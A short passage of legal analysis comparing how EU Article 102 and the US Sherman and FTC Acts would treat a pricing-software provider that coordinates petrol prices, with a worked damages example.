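A dominant provider probably faces more legal risk in the EU than in the United States. Article 102 protects customers and consumers as well as competitors, and its list of abuses is not exhaustive. An American plaintiff suing the same provider under Section 2 of the Sherman Act would have to reframe a complaint about petrol prices as one about competition between software companies.

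Article 102 does not apply to a provider that is not dominant, but the FTC could bring a case against one under Section 5 of the FTC Act. The limits of that power remain uncertain. Some states have also passed laws on shared pricing software, though the prospects for cases under them are mixed when customers do not know that the provider is coordinating their prices.

The difference in damages gives American plaintiffs a strong reason to look for an agreement. In the two-seller example, drivers overpay by 32,400 over 24 periods. They could recover that amount plus interest in an EU claim, or treble damages of 97,200 under the Sherman Act. But the Sherman Act claim would require evidence that the stations knowingly took part in a common scheme, and there would be no such evidence if the provider had acted alone.
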